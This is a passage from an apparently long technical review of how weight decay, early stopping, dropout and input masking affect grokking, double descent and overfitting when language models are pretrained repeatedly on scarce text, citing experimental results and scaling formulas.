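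Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer a different reason why weight decay matters. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, most of its gradient points along the weights themselves, so training mostly just scales up the logits. Eventually the logits become too large for the softmax to be computed accurately. If the correct logit exceeds the combined score of the others by 17, the softmax adds 1 and e^−17, or 0.00000004, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to 1. The loss becomes zero, the gradient for the correct class vanishes, and learning stops.

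"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reports that a fully connected network trained without regularisation on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113 never exceeded chance accuracy on the test set. When the softmax was replaced with a function that grows more slowly, the same network generalised, although its weight norm increased substantially. When the part of each update that points along the weights was removed, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. On the paper's account, weight decay works mainly by cancelling growth of the logits that does not change the predictions.

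Rounding also explains the loss spikes that often accompany grokking. While the loss rounds to zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks. When a few examples regain a gradient, Adam divides by the square root of this tiny average and takes a very large step. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) removed the spikes by computing only the loss in 64-bit precision.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the loss so that small terms are not lost at any numerical precision. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, the standard loss reached 61% test accuracy before a spike reduced it to 23%, while the corrected loss reached 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, final test accuracy was 94% with the standard loss and 100% with the corrected loss.

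Rounding errors therefore account for the spikes and for some failures to generalise without weight decay, but they are not the general cause of the delay. The corrected loss made grokking faster without removing it. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, also proved that grokking occurs in linear regression with weight decay, which has no softmax or runaway logits. In their model, training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that no unified explanation exists yet.

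### Test error that peaks and falls again

Double descent appears on ordinary image data, usually after researchers add wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 4,000 epochs, without weight decay or dropout. In some runs they gave up to 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks and transformers for translation.

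As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak was at the interpolation threshold, where the network can only just fit its training set. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error only plateaued there, and adding wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even with correct labels. Test error also peaked for the translation models, even with label smoothing of 0.1, so smoothing at that strength does not remove the effect.

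Training time had a similar effect. With 20% wrong labels, small networks kept improving on test data throughout training. Medium ones, which barely reached zero training error, improved and then got worse. Large ones improved, got worse as their training error approached zero, and then improved again. Nakkiran and colleagues describe both patterns in terms of effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Widening the network or training for longer raises this complexity, and test performance suffers when it is close to the number of training examples. More data can therefore hurt if it brings the number of examples close to the effective model complexity.

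"Deep Double Descent" explains the peak in test error as follows. A network just large enough to fit its training data has effectively only one way to do so, so wrong labels distort the whole function. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one that still performs well on new data. The paper offers this as an intuition for deep networks, though theory supports it for linear models.

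The peak over epochs may have a separate cause. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) attributes it to several overlapping bias-variance trade-offs, each with its own U-shaped curve, and shows that it also occurs in models too small to fit their training data. If so, overfitting can reverse during training without the model reaching the interpolation threshold.

### Tuning the L2 penalty

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, showed that the peak can disappear with the right L2 penalty. Their clearest case is ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty. For *d* independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, the expected test error is the average of

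*σ*² + Σ_*i* (‖*β*‖²*λ*²/*d* + *σ*²*γ_i*²)/(*γ_i*² + *λ*)²

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the targets, *β* the vector of true weights, *λ* the penalty and *γ_i* the strength with which the training data vary along direction *i*. Without a penalty, each direction that the data cover adds *σ*²/*γ_i*². When the number of examples is close to *d*, some directions are barely covered. A strength of 0.1 multiplies the noise by 100, and this produces the peak. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator, and the best value is *λ* = *dσ*²/‖*β*‖².

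The table gives approximate values of the formula for 500 inputs, *σ* = 0.5 and ‖*β*‖ = 1, where the best penalty is 125. No predictor can have an expected test error below 0.25, the variance of the noise.

| Training examples | Test error, no penalty | Test error, penalty of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 0.65 |
| 510 | 14.1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Near 500 examples, the penalty cuts the error by a factor of more than 20. Far from the peak it makes much less difference.

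The proof that error never rises with more data when the penalty is tuned covers only this kind of regression, with inputs of equal variance and noise that does not depend on them. A similar proof shows that the error never rises with model size when the models use random projections of the inputs. In a counterexample where the noise varied with the inputs, the error rose from under 8.16 with one training example to over 8.17 with two, even with the best penalty for each sample size.

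The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with correct labels and several strengths of weight decay. When each width used its best strength, test error was "largely monotonic" in width. No single strength was best for all widths, so developers have to tune weight decay separately for each width.

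An untuned weight decay does not give this protection. In the 2019 experiments, a convolutional network still showed the reversal during training with a weight decay of 0.0005. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied the decay on a ResNet-18 with 20% wrong labels, test error also peaked at an intermediate strength. Weakening the decay raises the effective model complexity, so a poorly chosen strength can put a network at the peak.

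### What a stopping rule would miss

In the division run, stopping at the first rise in validation loss would have ended training after about 100 steps, with accuracy at chance. A patience of 50,000 steps would also have failed, because validation accuracy barely improved for 99,000 steps after the network had fitted its training set.

Stopping early does less harm on image data, and how much depends on label noise. With 10% wrong labels, some of Nakkiran and colleagues' networks ended training with a lower test error than at their first minimum. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that the reversal needs a critical amount of label noise, and that simple early stopping fails only at intermediate noise levels. In Ranjan and colleagues' experiments with human labelling errors, test error recovered with 9% wrong labels but not with 40%, which fits this pattern.

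The 2019 paper lists 19 set-ups in which the researchers checked for a reversal during training. The reversal appeared in all 11 set-ups with added label noise and in none of the other eight. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent in model size is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. Early stopping also usually hides the double-descent peak in test error as model size grows, although the peak remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with correct labels.

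Grokking is also rare in ordinary training, which seldom uses so little data relative to the difficulty of the rule. Varma and colleagues add that the sudden jump needs a clean split between an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly, whereas a realistic task draws on many circuits that form at different speeds. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a related delay in models with 35 to 130 million weights. Their accuracy on grammar tests rose later for items where they had seen similar text less often in training. This is a lag between two groups of test items, not a recovery from overfitting.

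For most training runs with clean labels and plenty of data, stopping after a sustained rise in validation error therefore risks little. When labels are unreliable, or the network can only just fit its training set, it is safer to finish the planned run and return the best checkpoint, though this takes some extra compute. Tuning weight decay on the validation set is the other precaution, since it can remove the rise in error that would have triggered early stopping.

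## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

In language-model pretraining, tuning weight decay helps most when text is scarce. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Developers have usually shown a model each passage about once, so overfitting was seldom a concern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3%. If that continues, more training runs will have to repeat their data, which makes overfitting a concern again.

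### Why a single pass hardly overfits

In a single pass, every batch consists of text the model has not yet trained on, so the loss on a batch, measured just before the weight update, is a held-out loss. Storing a detail of one passage cannot lower the training loss later unless the same passage, or a close copy, appears again. Such duplicates do occur and are one reason models can recite some passages, but for most of the text the training and validation curves measure the same thing and stay close together.

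From the second pass onwards, the model trains on passages it has already fitted. Details it memorised on earlier passes lower the training loss, so this loss no longer estimates performance on new text.

Developers accept that risk because one pass over a small corpus teaches a model too little. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. After one pass, validation loss was between 4.87 and 5.30, and the largest model did worst. After 16 or 32 passes with well-chosen settings, it was between 3.34 and 3.62, and the largest model did best. One pass was only about 380 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, so the single-pass models had barely begun to learn.

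### More epochs and more parameters at the usual weight decay

When compute is the limit, a common rule named after the Chinchilla model is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 200 million tokens are enough for a model with 10 million parameters. Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do on 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, up to 140 times the recommended size.

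Kim and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW on text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, and used a validation set of about 4 million tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run and compared only the final losses. Their standard recipe used a weight decay of 0.1, a default many developers have copied from GPT-3, and they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size.

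For the model with 300 million parameters, training for more epochs first lowered the validation loss and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. Increasing the number of parameters roughly tenfold improved the validation loss by less than 0.1. The model with 600 million parameters had the best validation loss under the standard recipe, 3.75, and the largest model did worse.

Kim and colleagues attribute the decline at the largest size to overfitting. When they trained all four sizes for 4 epochs, training loss fell with size but validation loss still rose. The largest model also had an unusual shape, with 16 wide layers where the next size down had 24 narrower ones. But its shape cannot be the main cause of the decline, because the same model did best of the four once they tuned its weight decay.

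### Weight decay up to 32 times the usual strength

In the second recipe, Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. A full grid would have taken too many runs, so they searched step by step:

1. Start from a best guess for the three settings.
2. Train models that differ from it in one setting only, by one notch up or down. A notch doubles or halves the epochs or the decay, and moves the learning rate by a factor of about three.
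3. If one of these models is better, take it as the new starting point and repeat.
4. Stop when no neighbour is better.

The table compares the settings that worked best. The epoch counts and learning rates for the standard recipe come from the conference version by Kim and colleagues.

| Parameters | Standard recipe, decay 0.1: epochs / learning rate | Tuned recipe: decay | Tuned recipe: epochs / learning rate |
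|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 / 0.003 | 0.8 | 16 / 0.003 |
| 300 million | 8 / 0.001 | 1.6 | 16 / 0.003 |
| 600 million | 4 / 0.001 | 3.2 | 8 / 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 / 0.0003 | 3.2 | 8 / 0.001 |

Stronger decay let every model train for twice as many epochs before it overfitted. The loss now fell with each increase in size, and closely followed

loss = 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so the formula predicts that an unlimited model would reach 3.43.

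The gap between 3.43 and 3.75 is larger than the improvement Kim and colleagues measured, because no single model reached 3.43. The formula gives about 3.47 for the largest model, so about 0.28 of the 0.32 improvement comes from models they trained. The limit of 3.43 comes from a curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to four points, though it moved by at most 0.02 when they repeated the fit with other random seeds. The gain is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.008 for the 300-million-parameter model. The standard recipe would need an estimated 2.09 times as much text to match the largest tuned model.

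Weight decay had to be tuned separately for each model size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best value, 0.8, for all sizes, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. When they tuned the decay for each size but kept the smallest model's 16 epochs, the gains levelled off much sooner. This agrees with the theory and experiments on double descent, where the rise in error disappeared only when the penalty was tuned for each model size.

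### Why the benefit shows only at the end of the run

Kim and colleagues compared the best 300-million-parameter run with a weight decay of 0.1 against the best one with a weight decay of 1.6. With the stronger decay, training and validation loss fell much more slowly and stayed higher for most of the run, then dropped quickly near the end and finished lower. A comparison halfway through would have favoured the weaker decay.

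The fading of single examples under weight decay, described earlier for images, may explain this. Kim and colleagues used batches of 64 passages of 4,096 tokens, so one epoch of 200 million tokens takes about 760 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, 93% of a passage's contribution to the weights remains when the passage is next repeated. With a decay of 3.2, only about 9% remains. As the learning rate falls towards zero, the fading stops and the model can precisely fit the patterns that many passages share. Decay also causes larger effective steps in normalised layers, which would be another reason for the loss to stay high until the learning rate falls.

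If strong decay serves to stop the model from relying on a few passages, more varied text should reduce the need for it. An experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this. They trained new models on the original tokens mixed with a much larger amount of text generated by their earlier models, and the best decay was 0.1 again.

### Averaging several overfitted models

Kim and colleagues got a further gain from ensembles, which average the logits of several models trained separately on the same text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as more models of that size were added, and 3.17 if both the number and the size of the models grew.

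In nearly every setting, ensembles did best when their members were trained with half the decay and twice the epochs that worked best for a single model. These members overfit more, but in different ways, so averaging cancels part of their errors.

An ensemble of eight models needs eight times the compute of a single model to run. To avoid that, Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text that the ensemble had generated. It reached 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone.

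The lower losses also brought better benchmark scores. On three multiple-choice tests of everyday and scientific knowledge, the best ensemble scored about 9% higher on average than the best model from the standard recipe. Benchmark scores took about twice as many epochs to start falling as the validation loss took to start rising, a delay much like the one described earlier for other language models.

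### Diffusion language models lose most of their advantage

An ordinary, autoregressive language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model learns to predict randomly masked tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. The mask changes every epoch, so the same passage gives the model a different prediction task each time. Ni and colleagues and another group both reported that diffusion models reach lower validation loss than autoregressive ones when both train many times on the same text with a weight decay of 0.1.

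Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens and then strengthened the decay in both kinds of model. The table gives the validation losses.

| Recipe | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

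The diffusion models were ahead by 0.14 to 0.30 with a weight decay of 0.1, but with strong decay the autoregressive models were slightly ahead at every size. Most of the reported advantage of diffusion models therefore seems to come from comparing them with autoregressive models that had too little regularisation.

The drop from 3.88 to 3.42 was not due to decay alone, because the strongly regularised model with 257 million parameters also had a learning rate five times as high and trained for 16 epochs instead of 8. The diffusion models are a better test of decay because Xu and colleagues changed nothing else in them. The models' losses fell by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.29, with the largest drop in the largest model.

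The losses of autoregressive and diffusion language models are not strictly comparable. An autoregressive model predicts tokens in one fixed order, so multiplying its token probabilities gives the exact probability of a text. A diffusion model can fill in the tokens in any order, and its probability for the text is an average over the orders. If a two-token text gets a probability of 0.02 from left to right and 0.08 from right to left, the average is 0.05 and the exact loss is −log 0.05, or 3.00. The diffusion objective instead averages the losses for the two orders, 3.91 and 2.53, which gives 3.22. This average is never below the exact loss, so the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its exact loss.

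At a decay of 0.1, the diffusion models had the lower loss even though the measure put them at a disadvantage, so their advantage was real. At strong decay, a reported loss of 3.48 against an exact 3.42 does not show which model is better, and Xu and colleagues treat the two as comparable. Their protocol also slightly favoured the diffusion models, because it used the lowest validation loss from any epoch for those models but the loss at the end of training for the autoregressive models.

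### Training on masked inputs as well

Diffusion models withstood repetition fairly well even at a decay of 0.1, which suggests that random masking itself acts as a regulariser. Xu and colleagues added masking to an autoregressive model without changing its architecture. For each passage they draw a masking rate between 0 and 50%, replace that share of the input tokens at random with a special mask token, and let the model predict the next token as usual. The training loss is

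*L* = loss on the original passage + 0.4 × loss on the masked passage

The second term roughly doubles the compute per step. Once training is over, the model generates text exactly like any other autoregressive model.

Masking should make it harder for a model to use memorised passages. Suppose a model has trained 16 times on a news report that mentions an unusual village, a river and a date, and it uses ten such tokens to identify the report and reproduce what comes next. If masking rates are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, all ten tokens stay visible in about 18% of the masked copies. In the rest, the model has to predict the next token from more general patterns. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simplified model, in which the benefit grows with model size. However, the original passage remains in the loss, so masking weakens the incentive to memorise without removing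 it.

Masked inputs improved on strong weight decay at every model size and with all five random seeds. The gain was small, rising from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the average loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues chose the masking rates and the factor of 0.4 using the largest model on the same web text, then kept these values for 100 million tokens of program code, where the loss fell by 0.008 to 0.020. They estimate that, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

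In a token-by-token comparison of the two largest models, the masked-input model's loss was at least 1 lower on 6.6% of the validation tokens and at least 1 higher on 5.4%. The largest gains were mostly on common tokens that followed unusual text, such as rare names, mixed alphabets or broken words. In those places, a model without masking would be most likely to rely on irrelevant memorised text.

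The benchmark results are weaker evidence. The masked-input model beat the baseline on six of eight measures, and the largest gain was 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But the baseline scored 45.1% on BoolQ, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the rise to 55.3% is little evidence of better reading ability.

### Scarce text calls for stronger decay

The best weight decay depends on the amount of text per parameter. Xu and colleagues tuned the decay, epochs and learning rate separately for five model sizes and four amounts of text. The table shows the best decay and, after the slash, the number of epochs.

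| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 200 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 / 32 | 0.2 / 64 | 0.1 / 64 |
| 140 million | 0.8 / 32 | 0.4 / 32 | 0.2 / 64 |
| 257 million | 1.6 / 16 | 0.8 / 16 | 0.4 / 32 |
| 664 million | 1.6 / 16 | 1.6 / 16 | 0.8 / 32 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 / 16 | 1.6 / 16 | 0.8 / 32 |

The best weight decay increases with model size and decreases with the amount of text. The models that trained longest needed the least decay, so the number of epochs alone does not determine it. The smallest model did best at the usual 0.1, even though it trained for 64 epochs on the same 400 million tokens (5.6 per parameter). Kim and colleagues similarly found that when the ratio of parameters to tokens stayed the same, the best decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs near 16.

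For a fixed model and corpus, further repetition does favour stronger decay. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this effect on hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens for up to 16 epochs. An influential scaling law from 2023, a formula that predicts loss from model size and data, assumes that each extra epoch helps less but never hurts. Lovelace and colleagues added a term for overfitting. Its simplest form is

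loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))^*β* + *P* · *R* · *N*/*U*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *U* the number of different tokens, and *R* the number of epochs after the first. The first term is the loss that remains with unlimited data and parameters. The second is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third the cost of too little training. The last term grows with every repetition, and grows faster when the model is large for its corpus. At *R* = 0 it vanishes, and the formula becomes the one that developers use for a single pass.

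They compared decays of 0.1 and 1.0 with all other settings fixed. The stronger decay lowered *P* by about 70%, so by this formula a model could train for about three times as many extra epochs for the same overfitting penalty. In a larger comparison of four strengths from 0.1 to 3.0, *P* fell steadily as decay rose. The best strength was higher when the compute budget was larger and when text was scarcer.

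### Strong decay hurts in a single pass

In a single pass over the text, however, the same strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget. A single pass causes hardly any overfitting for the decay to prevent, and the decay also erases useful information. The size of the increase is uncertain, because Lovelace and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for the stronger decay, and the two settings act partly through their product.

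Their formula therefore predicts that strong decay will do worse than weaker decay when the compute budget allows only a little repetition, and better when it allows more. To test this, they computed the best model size and number of epochs for each decay strength at several compute budgets and trained those models. Lower perplexity is better, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

| Different tokens | Compute, FLOPs | Decay 0.1: parameters, epochs, perplexity | Decay 1.0: parameters, epochs, perplexity |
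|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 350 million, 6, 23.38 | 350 million, 6, 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5, 22.91 | 550 million, 6, 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 3 billion, 2, 23.13 | 1 billion, 6, 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 700 million, 5, 18.52 | 830 million, 4, 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion, 2, 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4, 16.63 |

The two weight decay strengths performed similarly near the predicted crossovers, at about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs for the smaller corpus and 10^19 for the larger. Beyond them, strong decay performed better. On 250 million tokens, roughly tripling the compute lowered perplexity by only 0.25 with a decay of 0.1, but by 2.59 with a decay of 1.0. With weak decay, the formula's predicted best use of the extra compute was a much larger model trained for only two epochs, because repetition had become too harmful.

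### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model. If a model trains for 4 epochs on 1 billion tokens and reaches the loss that a single pass over 3.1 billion tokens would give, its 3 billion repeated tokens have lowered the loss as much as 2.1 billion new ones would have, so each repeated token is worth 0.7 of a new one.

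On models with 23 to 361 million parameters, tokens in the second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of new ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs, where the training tokens include the repeats. That is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten or eleven at 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which there was a single-pass run on the same text did worse than that single pass, so for them repetition had done net harm.

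Larger models should train for fewer epochs when the corpus stays the same size. On 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Both results agree with Kim and colleagues' settings. Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe, so they did not test how stronger decay would change these counts.

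Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a scaling law to models with 14 to 600 million parameters and concluded that repeated tokens lose value as the amount of new text per parameter grows. Chai and Xiong found instead that the value broadly rises with training tokens per parameter. They suspect that the disagreement comes from the method. Qin and colleagues infer a token's value from a fitted law, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fit becomes a large error in the estimated value. When Chai and Xiong applied the same calculation to their own runs, the rising trend disappeared. Their direct measurements are therefore more convincing, although the two studies also used different optimisers and tuned weight decay differently.

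Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrases, which another language model wrote from the original documents, as a substitute for repetition. At 20 tokens of new text per parameter, paraphrases helped more than repeats in models below about 50 million parameters and less in models above about 190 million. Their formula predicts that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters, but that is more than ten times the size of any model they trained.

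### Dropout hurts in a single pass

Dropout has become less common in language-model pretraining. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, but the developers of newer open models such as LLaMA report none. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether models do better without it. They trained BERT, which predicts masked words, and two autoregressive Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters for a single pass over the data, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.3.

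Models trained without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. Without it, the Pythia models also did better on a grammar test, and BERT did better at answering questions after fine-tuning and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A dropout rate of 0.15 hurt the larger Pythia model less than 0.3 did. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended for reducing underfitting, was also worse than using none.

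This result is expected if dropout acts as a penalty, because a single pass leaves little memorisation for the penalty to prevent. However, the larger Pythia model trained on unusually small batches of four passages. Gradients from such small batches are already noisy, so the harm from adding dropout may be different in a large run.

There is less evidence on dropout with repeated text. Kim and colleagues did not test it, though they expected it to help further. Xu and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 in every model, so their comparisons do not measure its effect. They describe a 2025 study in which a weight decay of 0.5 and a dropout rate of 0.1 together made an autoregressive model with 600 million parameters competitive with diffusion models. Because the study combined the two, it does not show how much dropout contributed. NanoGPT Slowrun, a 2026 benchmark from Q Labs, is well suited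 to separating the effects of dropout and weight decay. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the benchmark fixes the training data at 100 million tokens of web text and ranks methods by validation loss, with no limit on compute.

### Changing the tokens between epochs

Masked inputs are one of several methods that alter the text itself instead of the network. Xu and colleagues list some close relatives:

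- Word and token dropout removes or replaces random tokens in the input, as a form of data augmentation.
- Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction hides a small fraction of the input tokens and then trains on ordinary next-token prediction. Its developers wanted better retrieval from long texts.
- A third method hides the tokens that are easiest to predict, and was designed for training repeatedly on a small specialised corpus.

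Chai and Xiong tested a different alteration, which randomly changes how the text is split into tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a word the same way every time. With random changes to its rules, "training" might become "train" and "ing" in one epoch and "tr", "ain" and "ing" in the next, so the model cannot rely on one exact sequence. This helped only when the text was repeated many times. The random splits also produce more tokens from the same text, which makes each epoch longer.

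The order of the repeats also affected the loss. Chai and Xiong divided a corpus into parts and trained on each part several times in a row before moving to the next. With the same model, text and number of repeats, this raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats over the whole run. Their formula for the loss added by repetition gives 0.09 bits per byte after five ordinary epochs for a model with as many parameters as tokens.

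### How small these experiments are

Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues drew their text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens in their main experiments, less than a millionth of the pool. Xu and colleagues trained each of their autoregressive models within a day on eight graphics processors. The largest model in any of these studies has 5 billion parameters, and Lovelace and colleagues caution that their fitted formula may not hold at the scale of frontier training.

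The ratio of text to parameters may matter more than absolute size. Kim and colleagues note that developers who want models that need little compute to run now train them on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The largest model Kim and colleagues trained had one token for every seven parameters, a ratio 14,000 times lower. Decays of 1.6 or 3.2 come from that setting, and the tables above suggest they would be too strong for a model with plenty of text.

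Repetition is more likely in specialised training, where good text on a subject such as mathematics runs out sooner. Kim and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. With the settings from earlier work, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.3% to 30.6%. Smaller batches raised it to 34.5%, several epochs to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models to 40.6%, above the 39.2% that a single model reached when trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay did not help here. One likely reason is that ordinary decay pulls the weights away from their pretrained values, as in the fine-tuning of BERT on wrong labels.
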